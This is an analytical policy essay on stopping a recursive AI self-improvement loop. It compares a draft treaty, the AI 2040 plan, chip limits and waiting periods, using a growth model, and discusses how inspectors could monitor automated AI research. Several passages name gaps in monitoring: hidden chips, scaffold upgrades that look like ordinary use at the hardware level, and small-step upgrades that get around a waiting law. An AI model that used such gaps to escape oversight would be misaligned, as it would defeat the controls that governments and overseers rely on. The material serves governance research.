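The draft restricts research mainly because better methods would defeat the limits on training. It lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Those chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally good model in about 27 days. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

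The draft is less clear about scaffolds. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change the weights, but in their commentary Scher and colleagues want the research ban to cover algorithms for running models too. Laboratories could keep improving their scaffolds and serving code if the definition prevailed, but would have to stop if the commentary did. The coalition could also limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth, which would remove most of the extra copies from new hardware.

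The greatest difficulty is automated research. To check the research ban, the treaty relies on interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. That might be feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, but inspectors can't interview millions of copies of a model and would have to monitor what the copies were doing instead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new AI system is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden research.

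They thought this gap was tolerable because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very much. They write that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, and that those controls would be more invasive. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under only high-level supervision, so models were at least close to meeting that condition. A treaty signed now would probably need the controls that the draft leaves out.

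### *AI 2040*'s rules on algorithms

*AI 2040* doesn't try to break the loop permanently. As Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the proposal, people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready. In the scenario, governments stop compute-heavy AI research for about six months in 2029, then let it resume in data centres that both sides can inspect.

From then on, a consortium of countries tries to get most improvement from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Governments can control chips more easily than algorithms, and companies would have to publish their algorithms even if the consortium then banned using them. The consortium would also prefer methods that help only in very large runs, because a small secret project couldn't use them. *Plan A* lists the question of how to encourage such methods as unsolved.

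New models would still help develop their successors, so pass-through (φ) would stay high. The ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise together, would slow the loop. AI systems that do AI research would have to run in the monitored research data centres, separately from those that serve customers. Inspectors could enforce the ceiling there, and if they tested each model together with its scaffold, the ceiling would restrict better scaffolds too.

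Whether the halt works depends on what a secret project could do with hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the two countries could track down about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But the project could use every published method, including the banned ones, so its slow progress depends on the consortium slowing research on algorithms.

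Some readers doubt that the plan would break the loop. One critic on LessWrong argues that most technical fields advance through open publication, so the plan should punish researchers for sharing new methods instead of requiring them to share. Another reader replies that most past progress in algorithms depended on scale, which would make a breakthrough on modest hardware unlikely. The authors are also unsure. In *Plan A*, one of them asks how much limits on large experiments would slow software progress, and suggests limiting total computing if they would not slow it enough.

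### Limits on chips

A limit on chips alone would leave every software route open. Laboratories could train new models, improve scaffolds and run more copies on the same hardware. In the growth model, φ would still be 1, and progress would accelerate if r were above 1.

A fixed supply of chips breaks the loop only if automated researchers have no substitute for the computing they need for experiments, because the effective r would then fall below 1. If they can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, a limit on chips only slows the loop. *Plan A* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

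Such a cut would mean removing or switching off most of the chips laboratories already have, whereas a freeze on production would only stop the supply from growing. A freeze would at least be practical to check. Scher and colleagues point out that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. One supporter of the chip-based variant thinks heavy restrictions on computing could gain 15 to 30 years.

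Limits on chips seem more useful alongside a training halt, where they would stop new hardware from adding more copies and keeping research fast.

### Keeping new models out of research

Amodei's waiting period would apply when a laboratory puts its new model to work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait. The company is also delaying the first large training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

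To see the effect of such waits in the worked example, suppose the laboratory still trains a new model every three months but has to wait before the model can do research.

| Wait before a new model does research | Software (S) after one year |
|---|---|
| None | 4,200 |
| 14 days | 2,600 |
| 60 days | 540 |
| 90 days | 210 |
| Forever | 42 |

A 90-day wait cuts the first year's progress by a factor of 20, because each wait delays every later generation. But the loop keeps accelerating, and software reaches 4,200 after about 18 months instead of 12. The wait makes each cycle longer but doesn't reduce how much of each improvement reaches the next generation. Its main benefit is time to test a model before it influences its successor.

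The wait also wouldn't affect better scaffolds for models that are already doing research, or cheaper copies of those models. If the law covered only large jumps in ability, a laboratory could avoid it by upgrading its AI researchers in small steps.

The last row of the table shows that a permanent ban on using new models for AI research would limit compounding as much as freezing the researchers' weights. The public could still get better models for medicine or office work. But those models would also be better AI researchers, and a laboratory could put them to work within minutes of deciding to break the rule. Inspectors would also have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, both inside the laboratory and among its outside customers. A training halt is easier to check because nobody would have the better model.

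Pausing particular research workloads, the option in Chan and colleagues' paper, goes further while it lasts because it stops the automated researchers themselves, so they can't improve scaffolds, cut running costs or add to the stored findings. Chan and colleagues describe such pauses as one of the incident-response procedures that governments would prepare with data centre operators. OpenAI briefly did something similar in July 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. After a pause of a few weeks, the loop could restart with everything still in place. A permanent pause would amount to a ban on automated research.

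They also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would cover gains from any source, whether new weights or a new scaffold. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose limits on computing because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A capability limit would therefore have to apply once the model exists, which brings back the problem of keeping the model out of research.

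### Whether every route has to close

In the online discussion of Scher's argument about frozen models, the participant who compared AI with computer chips claimed that governments would have to block every source of progress to stop most or all of it, because researchers would otherwise switch from pretraining to post-training, data or better use of existing models. That is probably right, but preventing progress from compounding requires less.

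Gains from different routes multiply. If a scaffold makes each researcher 20% more productive and better serving code allows 10% more copies, research effort rises by 32%. In the growth model, the φ values of the open routes are therefore summed. The loop breaks if their sum is below the threshold of 1/r, even if several routes remain open.

The rates of progress used earlier give rough values. In the low case, pretraining methods improve threefold a year, post-training and scaffolds together improve 1.5-fold, and the same chips can run 10% more copies. In the high case, pretraining methods improve twofold, post-training and scaffolds together improve 2.25-fold, and the same chips can run twice as many copies. The table assumes that scaffolds and post-training contribute equally, which is only a guess.

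| Routes left open | φ in the low case | φ in the high case |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper copies | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Cheaper copies and better scaffolds | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Cheaper copies, better scaffolds and post-training | 0.31 | 0.68 |

Even in the high case, a halt that forbids post-training stays just below the central range for the threshold, 0.53 to 0.83. A halt that allows post-training could exceed the threshold if r is near 1.9. If r is 3.2, the top of the interval for language models, the threshold is 0.31, and even a strict halt might not be enough.

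Small runs and stored findings don't fit into this sum, because small runs add almost nothing to φ until they catch up with the best existing model, and stored findings add almost nothing until large-scale training resumes. A halt can therefore leave both routes open for a while, but it must address them before then. It could lower the cap as methods improve, restrict the methods that small runs may use, or release the stored findings in stages.

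The same participant estimated how much inputs would have to be cut for a long delay if the software loop can sustain itself. Suppose an explosion is six months away on current trends. Holding computing and other inputs constant might put it off to a year, and delaying it for ten years would require cutting them at least tenfold. That figure assumes progress slows in proportion to the cut. Under *Plan A*'s best guess of how much progress slows, a tenfold cut would turn one year into six, and ten years would require a cut of about 19-fold. The ends of its interval imply cuts of roughly 13-fold and 69-fold for ten years.

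So "at least tenfold" is reasonable, and perhaps too low, for a policy that slows a working loop, but breaking the loop doesn't require it. Cutting inputs lowers the starting pace, g₀, but leaves the feedback intact. Reducing φ below 1/r stops the acceleration without any cut in inputs, although research may continue at a high pace for years. The participant described a similar slowdown for computer chips, where constant research spending might make progress quadratic or cubic instead of exponential. With a fixed number of researchers, long-run growth in the model is quadratic when β is 1/2 and cubic when β is 1/3.

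### Signs that a loop is still running

During a halt, an inspector would want to know whether the AI systems doing the research were still getting better, and whether each improvement was bringing the next one sooner. The inspector couldn't tell either from the number of discoveries, since a large workforce of fixed ability could still discover a lot.

As a direct test, an inspector could give the laboratory's current system a fixed set of unseen research tasks every month and record how much it completes for a given cost. The inspector could then repeat the test with the scaffold from the first day of the halt. If a digital fingerprint confirmed that the weights hadn't changed, any difference in results would come from the scaffold. Multiplying the gain per copy by the growth in copies per chip would give the increase in research effort from software, excluding growth from new chips.

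The next step is to compare growth over equal periods. In the worked example with φ at 0.5, research effort grows 6.4-fold in the first half-year, 2.9-fold in the second and 2.1-fold in the third. The loop is broken, although the first half-year's growth would look alarming on its own. With φ at 0.9, above that example's threshold of 0.83, research effort grows about 270-fold in the first half-year and 1,700-fold in the second. A falling growth factor means the loop is dying out, and a rising one means it is still accelerating. An inspector would need at least two periods to tell which is happening, and more if the measurements were noisy.

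Some of the most useful research tasks involve training a model, which a strict halt forbids. Under the draft treaty, a technical body could grant exceptions for safety evaluations. It would also test new models from permitted training runs and watch for new ways to improve old models' results, such as a much better prompting method. Scher and colleagues want it to do this even with research banned, because some progress may be impossible to stop.

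Inspectors could check the hardware for forbidden training. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to running models. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared computations to confirm that the operator had described them honestly. Neither measure would reveal a better scaffold, because running a model with one looks like ordinary use at the hardware level.

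Chan and colleagues list other figures that governments could require companies to report: the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the split of research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The share of contributions is weak evidence of a loop, since it also rises when people delegate more work to the same model. The spending split is more useful because it would improve estimates of r, and therefore of the threshold.

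Existing reporting laws wouldn't provide most of this information. Chan and colleagues find that these laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. An inspector would probably have to work inside the laboratory, and someone would need the authority to act quickly on the inspector's findings. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits on training and research immediately, but the tighter limits would last only 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep them.
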